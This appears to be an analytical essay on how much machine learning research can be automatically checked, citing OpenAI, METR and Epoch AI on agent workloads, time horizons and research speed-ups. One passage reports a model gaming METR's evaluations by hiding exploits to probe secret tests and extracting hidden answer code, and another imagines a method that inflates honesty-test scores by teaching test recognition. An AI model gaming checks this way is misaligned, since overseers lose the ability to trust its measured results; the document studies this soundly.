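Nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of how much machine learning research can be checked, or a count of the conference papers whose main claim is a theorem. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which used a framework from the research organisation Epoch AI to sort the work its researchers give to coding agents into six activities. These range from deciding what to do, through writing code and running experiments, to communicating results.

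According to 龙's report *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* on a Chinese news site, the agents' output grew in all six categories of work between January and August 2026. It grew most in research and infrastructure code, by 198,200 tokens per researcher per day. Technical help and review grew by 158,800, and starting, monitoring and debugging runs by 133,100. Deciding what to do, or whether to continue a project, remained a very small part of the total.

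Code and debugging often have tests, but their share of the tokens may overstate how much of the work is checkable, because tokens measure what agents write rather than what research needs. Researchers presumably give agents the tasks that agents do well, and deciding to stop a project takes far fewer tokens than carrying it out.

Hours would be a better unit for measuring how much research can be checked. OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), covers how its researchers spend their time. But even a complete record of their time wouldn't be enough to tell how much of the work can be checked, because an afternoon of analysing experiments can produce either an average that anyone can recompute or a hunch.

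A direct estimate would take a study along these lines:

1. Draw 400 papers at random from a year of the main machine learning conferences.
2. Have two experts independently split each paper into its claims and mark the ones that its conclusion needs.
3. For each claim, have them record the strongest check available and the check that the authors actually supplied.
4. Report how often the experts disagree, and the share of papers in which every needed claim has a strong check.

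If the true share were near half, a sample of 400 would estimate it to within about five percentage points. Disagreement between the experts could easily add more uncertainty than that, because they would have to judge whether a conclusion needs a claim. Companies also do a lot of research that never becomes a paper, so the study would need a second sample from their internal records.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist that asks whether they state the assumptions and give a complete proof for each theoretical result. Authors can answer that the question does not apply. The share of papers with any other answer would give an easy upper limit on the share whose main claim is a theorem.

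### METR's measurements

METR has measured AI systems both on research tasks that a program can score and on tasks that need a person's judgement. Its main unit is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each. If two people succeed in 2 hours and 8 hours, the task counts as 4 hours long.
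2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which it crosses 50 per cent.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designs them to be self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the older set of tasks.

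METR's original plot showed that the length of task leading models can complete was doubling every four months. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. With the update, METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

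The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could mean anything from about 4 to 23 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) concludes from 228 tasks and 26 models that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

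The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. In another task, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But an evaluation can presumably be competent without being one that a researcher would want to use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

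These results mainly measure models' ability. METR picked the scored tasks because a program could score them, so a long horizon indicates how hard a task models can do when a checker exists. The horizon could double again without a larger share of research becoming checkable. Likewise, the poor evaluations show that models were bad at designing evaluations. If models improve until METR's staff do want to use their evaluations, the check will still be the staff's opinion.

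A reliable checker makes an unreliable model more useful. Suppose a model succeeds in half its attempts. Without a checker, half of what the recipient accepts is wrong. A checker lets the recipient discard the failures, and five independent attempts would include at least one success 97 per cent of the time. Retrying helps less in practice because attempts at the same task are not independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A checker would make its output trustworthy, but retrying could solve only about two-thirds of the tasks.

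An automatic score is a weaker check than a proof checker's kernel, because a model can cheat to raise it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. Secret tests are also useful only while they stay secret, whereas a Lean statement can be public because knowing it does not help anyone fake a proof.

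Work that passes the tests may also fail to do the job. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of with an algorithm. For software, at least, the tests don't cover everything people want from the result.

AI also does not always do well at work that is easy to check. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Inference code is relatively easy to check, because researchers can time it and compare its output with a slower program's.

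Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to score them. He converts the models' general benchmark scores into time horizons at 80 per cent success. These are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own researchers' tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam considers two objections, that part of the gap may come from the conversion or from internal tasks that nobody could have completed. But a gap that large would be hard to explain if METR's tasks were typical of research.

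### Whether the checkable part is enough

One position is that checkable work can drive most progress in AI. Much of the field tries to improve numbers, such as the loss or the cost of a run, and a lab that can test thousands of ideas automatically needs little judgement about any one of them. 龙 reports that at OpenAI in mid-August, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a researcher worked.

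METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

The best company-wide evidence of AI speeding up research is METR's study of Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. Outsiders can't examine much of the basis for these conclusions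 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The public part of the case also has a circularity. It measures progress with an index of benchmark scores, so it shows that models are improving faster at things a program can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly cautions that the three measures on which it found a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify, and that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

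The speedup from automating checkable work also depends on how much of the research can't be checked. Suppose 80 per cent of the work is checkable, and AI does that part ten times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. The research then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the checkable part took no time, research would go only five times as fast. With the tenfold speedup, the uncheckable fifth would take up 71 per cent of the researchers' time. OpenAI has similarly warned that the tasks hardest to automate may take up more of researchers' time and become the new bottleneck.

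The opposing position is that the remainder decides whether the research is right, however little time it takes. If a lab chooses a benchmark that doesn't measure what it cares about, every certificate after that will be for progress on the wrong thing. So far people make most of these choices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that its "automated research intern" carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In all 24 of Tian and Narayanan's cases, people formulated the problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from an early test called InnovationEval that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development.

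The first position is more convincing for research on making models score better, because mistakes of judgement show up in the results. A lab that backs a bad optimizer wastes computing power, sees that the loss is no lower, and drops the optimizer. Safety research gets much less of this feedback. Suppose an AI system proposes a training method meant to make models more honest, and scores on an honesty test rise from 70 to 95 per cent. A certificate can establish both scores, but the method could have produced the same scores by only teaching the model to recognise the test, and people might not find out until after release. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher will also work on alignment, where a wrong judgement is most likely to pass the checks.

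### A drift towards checkable questions

If checking makes some results cheap, researchers will produce more of them. Suppose a lab splits its budget equally between questions with a strong check and questions without one, and gets ten results a year from each. If AI cuts the cost of the checkable results to a tenth, the same budget yields 100 of them and still ten of the others. The checkable share of the lab's output rises from 50 to 91 per cent, though no question has become easier to check. Someone who surveys conference papers every year could easily mistake this for progress on the questions that are hard to check.

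Epoch AI notes that programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning because a program can reward correct answers. Models therefore improve most at checkable work, which makes that work even easier to do and gives labs another reason to choose it.

Researchers who want to use checks that take little work have to state their claims precisely, which is healthy, and publishing predictions before large training runs would make many generalizations easier to judge. But the precise question is usually narrower than the original one. The NanoGPT Speedrun shows which method trains one small model to a set loss fastest, and the winning optimizer could still be a poor choice for the models people use.
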